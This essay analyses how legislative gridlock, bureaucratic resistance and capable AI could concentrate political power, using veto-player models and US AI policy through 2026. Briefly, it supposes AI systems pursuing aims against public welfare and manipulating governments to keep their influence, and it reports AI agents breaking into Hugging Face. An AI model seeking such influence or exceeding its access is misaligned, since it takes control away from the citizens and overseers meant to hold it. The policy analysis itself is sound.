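# AI, failing democratic institutions and the concentration of political power

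## How failing institutions and capable AI together could threaten liberty

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as reading documents, weighing options and drafting text. Governments do a great deal of this work. In recent years, writers on the American left and right, and at policy institutes of various political leanings, have warned about two developments that make each other worse: democratic institutions that function badly, and AI systems good enough to take over what those institutions fail to do. They fear that political power, the ability to make binding decisions and have them carried out, could shift away from elected bodies and the officials who answer to them, and that citizens would struggle to get it back.

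The argument depends on what three institutions do. A legislature (Congress in the United States, Parliament in Britain) makes laws, sets taxes and decides what the government may spend. The executive, under a president or prime minister, carries out the laws and commands the police and the armed forces. Neither could do much without the civil service, the permanent staff who pay pensions, inspect factories and issue permits, and who mostly keep their jobs when the government changes. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) borrows Woodrow Wilson's distinction between politics (who decides, and who makes the rules) and administration (what then gets done). The two overlap because no law is precise enough to settle every case, so the official who fills the gap exercises a little of the legislature's power.

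### The argument in six steps

1. Legislatures stop deciding. Parties, chambers and presidents block one another, and large problems go for years without new law. Political scientists call the range of policies that nobody can shift the gridlock interval. This step is an observation, clearest for the US Congress, though scholars dispute its extent.

2. Bureaucracies resist direction. Civil servants delay, dissent, ask for legal advice and sometimes leak, which slows or exposes what their superiors order. As Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It’s Time to Worry About DOGE’s AI Plans*, point out, a president's executive orders often have no real effect until public servants change what they do. This too is an observation, and not a new one.

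3. AI can do both kinds of work. Here observation covers only part of the ground. In 2023 the US government began an inventory of its own uses of AI and collected more than 1,000, among them crop forecasts, fraud detection, translation and the sorting of public comments. Bullock and colleagues note that most of these uses prepared information for a person who then decided. They found no AI agents, meaning systems that carry out varied multi-step tasks by themselves. Agents have improved a great deal since they wrote. That AI could also do a legislature's work, which includes getting the losing side to accept the result, is a forecast.

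4. Someone puts it there. This has begun. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting group in the Trump administration, was running sensitive government data through AI programs to find spending to cut. An official told the paper that the ultimate aim was to replace "the human workforce with machines". Replacement on that scale remains a forecast.

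5. The human checks that came with human staff disappear. An official can refuse an order, ask for it in writing or ring a journalist. Software that does the same job does none of this unless somebody builds it to. The premise describes how offices work now; the conclusion is a forecast.

6. The change is hard to reverse. This is a forecast as well, and it has the least behind it.

Deadlock and bureaucratic resistance give governments a motive to adopt AI. By themselves, these obstacles do no great damage to liberty, and up to a point they protect it, because they also slow oppression. No one involved needs bad intentions. A minister who wants disability claims settled in a week instead of a year has an excellent reason to buy AI software.

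The third step may be less essential than it looks. Eryk Salvaggio's *Anatomy of an AI Coup*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, describes AI as a technology "for manufacturing excuses", because a politician who wants to get rid of a regulatory agency only has to announce that AI can do its job. If Salvaggio is right, the checks can disappear whether or not the software works. But a government that replaced its staff with bad software would lose much of its competence along with its internal critics, so its tyranny would be clumsy. The more alarming versions of the argument depend on AI that can do the work.

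The claim that these changes would be hard to reverse is in some tension with the rest of the argument. Schneier and Sanders warn that future leaders may redirect the whole government "at the press of a button", where a president today must fire and replace tens of thousands of people. A successor could use the same system to undo the changes just as quickly, but only after gaining control of it. A leader who commands obedient agencies has more means of staying in office, and a successor who wants to restore the old checks would have to hire and train a new civil service. Both points are plausible but untested, because no country has yet automated its administration to that depth.

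### Three senses of liberty

Whether any of this threatens liberty depends on what the word means, and writers on the subject use it in at least three ways. Suppose a woman rents a flat from a landlord who never troubles her. She keeps a dog, paints the walls and comes home when she likes, so she has liberty as non-interference, which means being left alone to act as one chooses. But she has no lease and he could evict her next week, so she thinks twice before complaining about the boiler. She lacks liberty as non-domination, which means not being subject to anyone's unchecked power, even if the holder uses it kindly.

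Now suppose she gets a lease that a court will enforce, so the landlord can no longer act on a whim. The terms, however, come from a housing board she cannot vote for, petition or remove. She still lacks self-government, the shared power of citizens to make, contest and change the rules they live under. If the tenants bought the building and ran it by majority vote, she would have a share in that power, though the majority might vote to ban the dog.

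A well-run automated state could resemble the kind landlord. It might pay benefits on time, answer letters the same day and leave most people in peace, so anyone who cares only about non-interference would have little to object to. But people could still lack liberty in the other two senses. *Bruce Schneier's Testimony*, given to the House of Representatives in 2025, includes a concrete case. US agencies have kept their records on citizens in many separate databases, which limits what any official or thief can do with them. Combining the databases greatly increases the power of whoever holds the data, and this is a loss of non-domination even if nobody has misused a record.

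The same distinction bears on the common objection that the technology is neutral and its effects depend on who uses it. *AI in Government*, an essay written for Schneier on Security some months after Musk left DOGE, expresses the hope that a different administration could use the same tools to benefit the public. That could happen, but a citizen whose freedom depends on which administration is in office is, like the tenant without a lease, still subject to someone else's discretion.

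Different writers defend different liberties. *Misalignment by design*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, is mostly about government interference. The institute fears that government will "use AI to scale its own judgment", and it counts income payments financed from AI's profits among the threats. It proposes keeping computing, power supply and networks in private hands, which would restrain the state but do nothing about the power of the private owners, which other writers fear more.

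### Who would hold the power

There are three candidates, and much of the literature slides from one to another within a paragraph.

The most familiar threat comes from leaders who command AI. Schneier and Sanders argue that if welfare, immigration and business regulation were automated, a leader could change a single instruction to steer benefits towards one group, pick out people for detention or call inspectors off a favoured company. One office would hold the discretion that now lies with thousands of officials, most of whom serve longer than any president. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has developed this worry for the American presidency in a lecture.

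In *Frontier Politics*, an essay for openDemocracy, Diez (2026) describes the leading AI laboratories as free from democratic oversight while they act "almost like states" in their economic weight and their capacity to disrupt institutions. That comparison is loose, since no laboratory can tax or imprison anybody. Schneier and Sanders make the narrower and stronger point that a handful of firms choose what the most widely used models learn from and which instructions they follow, and can alter a model's leanings in ways that outsiders cannot see. They add that these firms are open to pressure from political leaders and have reasons to court them, so the leader and the company may be hard to tell apart in practice.

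Finally, power could pass to AI systems themselves. Bullock and colleagues describe an extreme form in which systems develop aims that conflict with public welfare and manipulate government to keep and extend their influence. In a less dramatic form that is easier to imagine, officials keep signing decisions they no longer have the time or knowledge to judge. Some people would welcome AI rule and defend a handover, which is a deliberate transfer of final authority over society from people to AI.

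These dangers need to be distinguished because protecting against one can worsen another. An AI system that always obeys will not rule in its own right, but it is the ideal tool for a leader who wants no argument. A company that programs its model to refuse certain orders restrains the leader but also gains a veto over the government. Bullock and colleagues state that solving the technical problem of control would not solve the political one. If AI systems are controllable and nobody has deliberately built in ways for many people to steer them, they expect control to centralise and very few actors to make the decisions. To tell the cases apart, one can ask who would prevail in a disagreement: whether the leader can overrule the company, whether the company can switch the system off, and whether anyone can still do the work without it.

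### The narrow corridor

Bullock, Hammond and Krier take their general theory from *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson ask why liberty is so rare in history. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that it survives only while state and society are both strong and neither gets far ahead. Slides on the book, hosted by the World Bank, plot the power of society against the power of the state. Society here means everyone outside the elite, and its power consists of norms against hierarchy and the ability to mobilise from below. The state means public institutions and the elites who control them.

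Each region of the chart has its own type of Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's name for the all-powerful state. The Leviathan is absent where society is strong and the state hardly exists, as among the Tiv people of Nigeria. It is despotic where the state dominates, as in China. The corridor between these two regions contains the "shackled" Leviathans of the United States and Britain.

Communities without a state prevent violence through strict customs that limit freedom, which Acemoglu and Robinson call the cage of norms. MIT News summarises their view that a state can break this cage but will itself stifle freedom unless social groups restrain it. Staying in the corridor takes continual effort. In the getAbstract Journal interview *The Emergence of Liberty Is Perhaps Even More Surprising than Economic Growth*, one of them explains that leaders and bureaucrats continually try to loosen the controls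 on them while parts of society push back. In their book, they call this race the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in place.

Bullock and colleagues ask what happens to the balance of power between state and society when one side gets artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that matches or beats 90 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They see two ways a society could leave the narrow corridor in which that balance protects liberty.

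The first leads to an over-strong state. Governments can regulate only what they can measure, and AI that reads camera feeds, payments and messages in real time would let them measure far more. It would also make monitoring cheap, which could make perfect enforcement possible, with every breach detected and punished. The authors cite a recall that US regulators imposed on Tesla in 2022 because its driving software rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers do the same every day and the police mostly let it go, but once software did the driving, every instance was visible and the tolerance ended. This matters little for stop signs, but enforcing all laws this way would remove the leniency that lets people live with outdated or badly drafted rules. The authors see one benefit, that legislators might at last have to repair such rules.

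A parallel change takes place inside the agencies. Public administration scholars distinguish street-level bureaucracies, in which the official at the counter has some say in the decision, from system-level ones, in which designers write the decision into software beforehand and few front-line staff remain. AGI would extend the second form to work that has always needed human judgement. This shift, more than surveillance, connects the corridor to the fifth step of the argument, because part of society's control over the state depends on the people who staff it.

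The other danger is that the state loses its authority. If individuals, firms and criminal groups adopt AI faster than governments do, they can build financial structures and false identities that no agency can penetrate, or overwhelm regulators with the activity of billions of software agents. Organisations built around AI from the start may outperform public bodies so visibly that people stop turning to the state. Power then goes to whoever can still get things done, and citizens have no vote over them.

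Users of the framework rarely mention that there is no unit for measuring the power of a state or a society, so nobody can say how wide the corridor is or how far AI would push a country. The framework is also hard to prove wrong, because it predicts either too much state power or too little. It is more useful when one looks for specific signs of each failure. Rising rates of automatic penalties and less discretion for front-line officials would suggest despotism, while falling tax collection and widely ignored rules would suggest a state that is too weak. A country could show both sets of signs if its state were overbearing towards benefit claimants but unable to control large firms.

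A reviewer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also criticises the theory, arguing that states often reinforce the cage of norms instead of breaking it, as Saudi Arabia has done, so the case for a strong state does not justify giving it unlimited power. AI strengthens this objection, because a government able to enforce every traffic rule could also enforce every religious or moral rule.

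Bullock and colleagues also see ways AI could protect liberty. A legislature relies on agencies to carry out its laws, but those agencies may have other priorities, which economists call a principal-agent problem. AI systems that faithfully carried out the statute would give the legislature more power than it has today. They also imagine personal AI agents that argue for each citizen's interests before public bodies, which in the corridor's terms would help society keep up with the state. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) similarly argues that every democratic use of AI should decentralise power rather than concentrate it. The outcome then depends on whose instructions the faithful system follows when the statute is vague or the president reads it differently from Congress. Under present arrangements it would usually follow the executive's,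 since the executive runs the agencies.

### Where the argument comes from

The idea that machines might make up for inadequate politics is almost as old as the computer. On 28 December 1948 the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle reviewed Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* and imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine, that might one day compensate for the brain's "present obvious inadequacy" in handling ordinary politics. Dubarle treated government as a game with very many players. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player and could offer each of the others a choice between ruin and planned cooperation. But people react to predictions and change the rules as they play, which makes the forecasts unstable. Dubarle saw only two ways to stabilize them, and people would lose self-government under both. Either a skilled player exploits the ignorance of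 the mass, or the mass willingly refers its decisions to one or a few players with arbitrary privileges.

Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, but he thought the real danger was that a person or a bloc of people would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. He considered the machines themselves "far too crude and imperfect" to take control of humanity. Each generation of AI since has weakened that reason for dismissing the machine as a ruler, but not his warning about the people who would use it.

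The writer Jacob Siegel brought the modern American version of this argument to Congress on 16 May 2023, when he testified at the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in Government*. The American Mind, a magazine of the conservative Claremont Institute, published an adaptation titled *Black-Boxing Democracy*. Its central story is set in western Afghanistan in 2012. After a decade of war, the US military could no longer say clearly what it was trying to achieve, and it turned to databases and predictive software to fill the gap. The software was supposed to forecast ambushes and win over the population. Instead, on Siegel's account, questions of policy became questions of data, and leaders lost sight of what victory or peace would mean.

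Siegel's account of how technology is used where political decision-making has failed is vivid, but it rests on his experience of one war. He does not mention deadlock in Congress or resistance in the civil service. He also told the senators that the government's primary use of AI was as a political weapon to censor information. The federal inventory does not support that claim, since the uses Bullock and colleagues found in it are overwhelmingly clerical and technical.

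Ferial Saeed gives a more careful version of the argument in *Don't Tread on Me* (2026), written for the Stimson Center, a foreign-policy institute in Washington. Saeed argues that AI can institutionalise democratic drift but does not cause it. Decades of growing presidential power had already moved the United States towards a government that people accept for its performance rather than because they consented to it, and voters seldom punish politicians for undemocratic acts, even acts they dislike. AI makes such a government easier to run. Saeed would call the use of AI legitimate on two conditions: an identifiable human must answer for each decision openly enough that citizens can contest it, and schools must teach people to use AI without giving up their own judgement. The demand that power be contestable is close to the idea of liberty as non-domination.

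Her evidence comes from older and simpler systems than those the argument concerns. Some US courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that COMPAS's workings were opaque but still rejected a challenge to its use. In Florida, police repeatedly visited residents whom software had flagged as likely offenders and fined them for things like overgrown grass. A former officer told the *Tampa Bay Times* that the policy was to make their lives miserable until they moved or sued. Human officers carried out this policy, so relying on human staff doesn't guarantee restraint. But the public learned about it partly because one of them talked, and a lawsuit ended the programme in 2024.

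Siegel regards the technology as a threat to self-government in its own right, while Saeed thinks the harm depends on the institutions that adopt it. Other countries can help to settle this disagreement. Taiwan runs online policy debates to which its agencies respond, and Estonia opens nearly all government documents to citizens, who can use them to contest decisions. Digital government does not seem to have pushed either country out of the corridor, which favours Saeed's view. She warns against reading too much into these examples, since both countries are small, fairly homogeneous and under outside threat, and their centralised systems would fit poorly with American federalism. If she is right that institutional failure came first, an explanation has to start with the growth of presidential power before the software arrived, which happened partly because Congress left room for it.

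## How deadlock in legislatures moves power to other bodies

When a legislature cannot agree on a new law, the old one stays in force, and presidents, ministers, agencies and judges decide how to apply it. The harder it is for legislators to overrule these officials, the more policy the officials decide themselves. In simple cases, political scientists can work out how much freedom this gives the officials.

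### Veto players

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as any person or group whose agreement is needed to change policy. The United States has three: the House, the Senate and the president. In Britain, a government with a solid majority in the House of Commons is close to being the only veto player.

Suppose every possible policy on how strictly to regulate AI companies lies on a line from 0 (no rules) to 100 (the strictest rules anyone proposes), and two legislators must both consent to any change. One wants 35, the other wants 65, and each prefers policies closer to that point. If current policy is at 50, the first legislator will object to a move to 55 and the second will object to a move to 45. One of them will likewise object to any change from a point between 35 and 65, a range called the gridlock interval. When current policy is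 outside that range, they can agree on a change, such as a move from 20 to 40, which both would prefer.

Suppose the law sets policy at 50, and changing it requires the agreement of two legislators, one who prefers 35 and one who prefers 65. The head of the agency that carries out the law wants much stricter rules, so she reads its vague phrases as strictly as she can, until policy in practice stands at 65. The legislator at 35 proposes a bill to restore 50, but the legislator at 65 refuses because he already has the policy he wants. If the agency had gone to 80, both legislators would have preferred 60 and passed a law to set it there. The agency head can therefore put policy anywhere from 35 to 65 without being overruled. If an election replaces the two legislators with others at 20 and 80, that range doubles from 30 points to 60, although nobody has voted to give her more power and her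 legal authority hasn't changed.

If two legislators must both agree to change a law, adding a third whose position lies between theirs makes no difference, because the outer two already block everything the middle one would block. Only the distance between the extremes matters, so Tsebelis expected judges and bureaucrats to be strongest in countries with several veto players who are far apart. In Britain, by contrast, Parliament overrode a court within months. The Supreme Court ruled in November 2023 that ministers could not send asylum seekers to Rwanda because the country was not safe, and by the following April Parliament had passed an Act declaring Rwanda safe.

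### The American hurdles

Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) applies similar reasoning to the rules of the US Congress. For most bills, it takes 60 of the 100 senators to end a filibuster, the tactic of prolonging debate to prevent a vote. Overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. If the senators are lined up from left to right and the president is on the right, policy can move right only if the 41st senator from the left agrees, since 60 votes are impossible otherwise, and it can move left against the president's wishes only if the 67th agrees. Existing policies that fall between those two senators' positions therefore can't be changed.

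A party can control the House, the Senate and the presidency without controlling both of those pivotal votes, so Krehbiel's model predicts gridlock under unified as well as divided government. The Republicans had all three from January 2025, with 53 senators. Eighteen months later, Roll Call's *Can the GOP trifecta meet their ‘mandate’ moment?* (2026) reported a view in Washington that unified control was "not all it's cracked up to be". Their largest achievement, the tax and spending law of July 2025, passed through reconciliation, a procedure for budget measures that needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

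William Howell's *Power without Persuasion* (2003) adds a president who acts first by issuing an order. Congress and the courts must then decide whether to respond. If the president is at 90 on the line, most of Congress is around 40, and the member whose vote would complete a two-thirds majority is at 75, the president can order a policy of 75 and keep it. Most members would rather have 40, but the president will veto any bill that moves the policy there, and the member at 75 has no reason to help override the veto. On Howell's account, presidents have good reason to act alone when Congress cannot legislate at all, and also when it is about to pass sweeping changes they oppose, which a more moderate order might prevent.

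National emergencies show how deadlock in Congress moves power to the president. A 1976 law allowed Congress to end an emergency by a vote of both chambers, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled out that kind of vote in another case, so Congress rewrote the law to require a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 Donald Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had declined to fund in full. Majorities in both chambers voted to end it, but Trump vetoed their resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of an override. Around fifty national emergencies are in force today, the oldest dating from November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze the Iranian government's assets. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by legal scholars published by Lawfare, describes the routine use of emergency declarations as a long-term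 erosion of checks on the president, one that fast-moving AI threats could speed up.

### What the line leaves out

The simplest version of the model leaves out courts. In practice, the agency head in the example can go to 65 only if judges accept that the law's wording allows it. Her freedom is therefore limited to the gridlock interval or the range of plausible readings of the law, whichever is narrower.

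Deadlock over spending weakens the executive. When the US Congress passes no new law on air pollution, the old rules continue, but when it passes no spending bill, most agencies lose the authority to spend. This happened on 1 October 2025, and much of the government stayed closed for 43 days, at that time the longest shutdown in the country's history. The administration still found some room to act, sending layoff notices to about 4,000 federal workers during the closure until a judge stopped it. The deal that reopened the government reversed the layoffs.

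With two issues, each policy is a point on a plane instead of a line. If the two legislators prefer different points and weigh both issues equally, the only policies they would not agree to replace are those on the straight line between their positions. For any other policy, they can find a nearby one that both prefer, usually by trading a concession on one issue for a gain on the other. In theory this leaves an agency very little freedom, but such bargains take time and trust, and Congress tends to make them in a few enormous bills at the end of a session.

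The assumption I'd worry about most is hidden in the word "prefers".

The model assumes that legislators care about where policy ends up, not which party's president put it there. But a Republican legislator whose preferred policy is at 35 may let a Republican president move policy to 80 rather than vote against the party's leader. The Lawfare agenda describes Congress as driven more by partisanship than by a shared wish to defend its powers, and cites its "frequent acquiescence" to presidents who encroach on them. When Congress acquiesces in this way, the executive has more freedom than the gridlock interval implies.

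### Is Congress really deadlocked?

By the usual measure, the number of laws passed, the US Congress is doing very little. According to USAFacts' *How many laws has Congress passed in its current term?* (2026), the 119th Congress, which began in January 2025, had passed 149 laws by 2 December 2026. The average for a full two-year term since 1981 is 455. Members had introduced about 17,500 bills, and fewer than one in a hundred had become law. Only the previous Congress had passed fewer laws by the same stage, with 137.

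These mid-term counts somewhat exaggerate the problem, because Congress passes so many laws at the very end of its term. The previous Congress finished with 274 laws, twice its total a month earlier. The current one had enacted 121 by mid-October (DeSilver, 2026, *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive*) and added 28 in the next seven weeks. Even so, 274 is far below the average. Counting laws also gives renaming a post office the same weight as a thousand-page budget act, and modern Congresses put more into each bill.

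Gallup found that 15 percent of Americans approved of Congress in October 2025, during the government shutdown. The lowest approval it has recorded is 9 percent, in November 2013, soon after an earlier shutdown.

David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) is the classic case against the idea of deadlock. Mayhew listed the important laws enacted between 1946 and 1990 and found that Congress passed about 13 per term when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, and about 12 when control was split. Sarah Binder replied in *Stalemate* (2003) that the number of laws means little unless it is compared with the number of problems that needed one. She used newspaper editorials to list the issues of the day and checked how many Congress had dealt with. By this measure, deadlock has grown as the parties have moved further apart, and in 2011–12 Congress failed to act on nearly three-quarters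 of the most prominent issues.

In *The Limits of Party* (2020), James Curry and Frances Lee tracked the stated priorities of majority parties in Congress from 1985 to 2018 and found that about half failed outright. Most of those that succeeded had substantial support from the other party, as most laws still do, which weakens the claim that Congress has stopped working. But it also means that a majority party usually cannot enact the contested parts of its programme, and those are the parts a president is most tempted to carry out by executive action.

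It is harder to establish whether presidents step in when Congress stalls. *When Congress Stops Passing Laws, Someone Else Starts Making Them*, from the newsletter Déjà vu Politics (2026), sets the falling number of laws beside a rise in executive orders, from 162 in Joe Biden's four years to 288 under Trump between January 2025 and 1 October 2026. But some presidents like to govern by order. Franklin Roosevelt issued more than 3,500 orders while Congress was passing the New Deal, and Trump signed most of his in 2025, when his own party controlled both chambers.

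The 119th Congress may have been less deadlocked than deferential. Norman Ornstein, who has studied Congress for more than fifty years, gave it failing marks on nearly everything in *Report Card for the 119th Congress* (2026), including oversight of the executive and protection of its own powers. Its best mark was a D-minus for legislation. The Senate does not need sixty votes to hold a hearing or question a cabinet secretary's conduct, so the filibuster cannot explain the failing marks, but a majority's choice not to use its powers can. The difference matters because a legislature that cannot act may recover when its rules or members change, whereas one that prefers not to act will go on handing over power under any rules.

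### Deadlock and backsliding in other countries

V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, reported in its annual survey in March 2026 that the United States was no longer a liberal democracy, its term for a country with fair elections and effective checks on the executive. The country's score for the legislature's ability to constrain the executive fell by about a third in a single year. Freedom House, a research and advocacy group in Washington, recorded a twentieth consecutive year of decline in freedom worldwide, with 54 countries losing ground and 35 improving. Both surveys rely largely on expert judgement, which makes small changes unreliable, but both show a decline.

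Neither survey shows that deadlock causes democratic backsliding, and several of the best-known cases count against the idea. Viktor Orbán won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010 and rewrote the constitution without needing anyone else's consent. In El Salvador, Nayib Bukele's party won a similar majority in 2021 and dismissed the constitutional court's judges on the new assembly's first day. Neither leader faced enough veto players to stop him. Germany before Hitler fits the deadlock theory better. Déjà vu Politics notes that its parliament passed five laws in 1932 while the president signed more than 60 decrees. An executive can evidently gain power when the legislature is too divided to stop it or too loyal to try, and both conditions were partly present in the United States in 2025 and 2026.

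### What courts and voters took back

American courts still overrule presidents on important matters. During 2025 Trump taxed imports from nearly every country under a 1977 law that gives presidents economic powers in an emergency. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the law does not authorise tariffs. Importers had already paid well over 100 billion dollars. Trump immediately turned to a 1974 trade law, which allows a tariff of up to 15 percent for 150 days. Only Congress can extend that tariff, so deadlock limits the president's power under this law.

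In November 2026 the Democrats took seven Senate seats from the Republicans to reach at least 54, according to Mesa's *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (2026). They also won at least 258 of the 435 House seats, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). This was a landslide by modern standards, but it did not shift the pivotal votes, in Krehbiel's terms. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, and ending a filibuster takes 60. From January 2027 the Democrats will need Republican help to reach any of these thresholds.

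Dorf (2026), in *What Can Congressional Democrats Accomplish While Trump Has a Veto?*, points out that a Democratic majority can refuse to fund the president's priorities through reconciliation, leaving him to choose between signing the budget and shutting down the government. It can also hold hearings, but punishing an official who refuses to appear would depend on Trump's Justice Department, and Trump could promise a pardon. Some bills may avoid a veto, as a bipartisan housing bill did in July 2026 when Trump let it become law without his signature.

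Congress can also sue the president, within limits. Dorf expects courts to hear a complaint that the president has taken over a power the Constitution gives to Congress, such as the power to spend, but not one that he is breaking or ignoring a statute. That leaves a large gap, because an executive that stretches an old law is usually breaking or ignoring a statute.

### How AI policy got made without a statute

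AI regulation shows each of these mechanisms. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported in September that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of proposals. Congress has enacted only narrow laws. A 2025 law requires websites to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-made fakes. Earlier laws mostly fund research or organise the government's own use of AI. No federal statute sets safety rules for frontier models, the most capable current systems.

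Much of the disagreement is about the states, several of which have passed AI laws. Technology companies would prefer a single federal standard that overrides these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from the Republican budget bill. After another attempt to block state laws failed that autumn, Trump signed an executive order in December directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court. He was using an order to pursue something Congress had declined to enact, much as Howell's model would predict. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law, and the states continued to regulate AI.

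Legislators looked for a deal that would pair federal safety rules with overriding state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the leading laboratories would undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators tried a stronger version, which would also override state laws but would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

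Presidents, meanwhile, made policy alone. In 2023 Biden ordered AI companies to share safety test results with the government, and Trump scrapped the order on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026). In July 2025 Trump issued three more. One of them requires agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy and ideological neutrality first, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). Another order followed on 2 June 2026, asking agencies to work with companies to find and fix weaknesses in software. Presidents can issue and cancel orders quickly, so companies cannot plan around them for longer than a presidential term.

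They can also be less open than laws, which have a public text that anyone can read and challenge. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that in August 2026 the administration was keeping its rulebook for frontier models private, which annoyed smaller laboratories. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), an open letter from the advocacy group ARI, asked the White House to publish the rulebook, partly because members of Congress needed to see it to write a law. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants mandatory disclosure and court review of any government attempt to restrict an AI model, and possibly a power for Congress to overrule it.

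### The commitment of 29 September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a two-page document at the White House. The fullest account of its terms is by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

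1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including checks that it does not break into other systems.
2. An internal team that confirms the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

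The deal is a sensible list of good practice and resembles the way banks organise their risk controls, but it creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, "almost like a constitution". A constitution, however, binds those who hold power and gives others a way to enforce it. Görgen (2026) notes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the audit reports or can impose a penalty. The public might therefore never know if a company ignored its auditor.

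The signatories' text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start". The precedent from the Biden administration is discouraging. In September 2023 the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced the new commitments and described such promises as a bridge to government action. The main action that followed was an executive order, which Trump scrapped fifteen months after Biden signed it.

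Deadlock in Congress and Trump's opposition to regulation probably both contributed to the White House's pact with AI developers. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the pact a stopgap for legislation that Trump opposes and on which Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the proposals of an earlier House task force were obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Trump had reason to prefer a promise to a law, and a divided Congress offered no law as an alternative. The signing came about two weeks after news of the Senate draft. That timing fits Howell's account of a president who acts early to forestall Congress, but nothing published so far establishes that motive.

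The commitment gave Trump no new legal powers. Most of the discretion stayed with the companies, which choose their own auditors and whose directors read the results. Some of it went to state legislators. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), issued by the sponsors of three state laws on frontier models and published by the New York State Assembly, called recent misbehaviour by AI agents "a warning shot to us all". Courts are gaining a role too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law. A judge may decide who is responsible for an AI agent's actions before any federal legislator does.

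The new Congress may regain some of this power. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) suggests that the midterms could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though not an end to the patchwork of state laws. Trump could veto a standard, but not oversight. Dorf explains that the Senate can go to court to enforce a subpoena against a private person or firm, although a statute exempts executive officials acting in their official capacity. A Senate committee could therefore demand the audit reports that stay inside the companies under the September commitment, without needing House Republican votes or the president's signature.

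## Why leaders want to automate the civil service, and how far they have gone

Whether a US president gets a law through Congress or signs an order instead, he needs about two million civilian employees to carry it out, and he appoints only around 4,000 people himself. In 1952 Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a general used to being obeyed, would sit in the Oval Office saying "do this" and "do that", and that nothing would happen. Software that follows instructions has an obvious appeal to anyone in that position.

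### Why officials are hard to steer

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic explanation in *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1922. A modern state runs on full-time officials who have trained for the work, keep the files and know the rules. Ministers have less expertise than these officials, who protect their advantage by keeping much of what they know to themselves. A minister can't dismiss them all, because nobody else knows how to pay the pensions. Weber concluded that a mature bureaucracy is among the hardest social structures to destroy. He also argued that because officials follow impersonal rules, a bureaucracy will work for anyone who controls the top of it, so an occupying army need only replace the most senior people.

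Legislatures have a principal-agent problem with agencies, and a minister has one with her officials, who know more about the work than she does. Suppose an office that issues building permits needs $60 million a year, and the minister would pay up to $100 million to keep it. Only the head of the office knows the true cost. He asks for $95 million, she agrees because it is below her limit, and he spends the extra $35 million on staff and comforts that the work doesn't require. The economist William Niskanen built a theory of ever-growing government on this reasoning in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). Many officials want a quiet life more than a big budget, and others care more about their agency's mission than the minister does, but any of these motives can lead officials to use what they know against her.

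Governments gave up much of the power that private employers have to fire staff, and for good reason. American presidents used to hand out public jobs as rewards, until a disappointed office-seeker shot James Garfield in 1881 and Congress began to require competitive exams. Later laws required managers to give a reason for firing someone and gave employees a right to appeal. In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered the creation of a new category of policy staff with far weaker protection. His personnel office expected it to cover about 50,000 posts.

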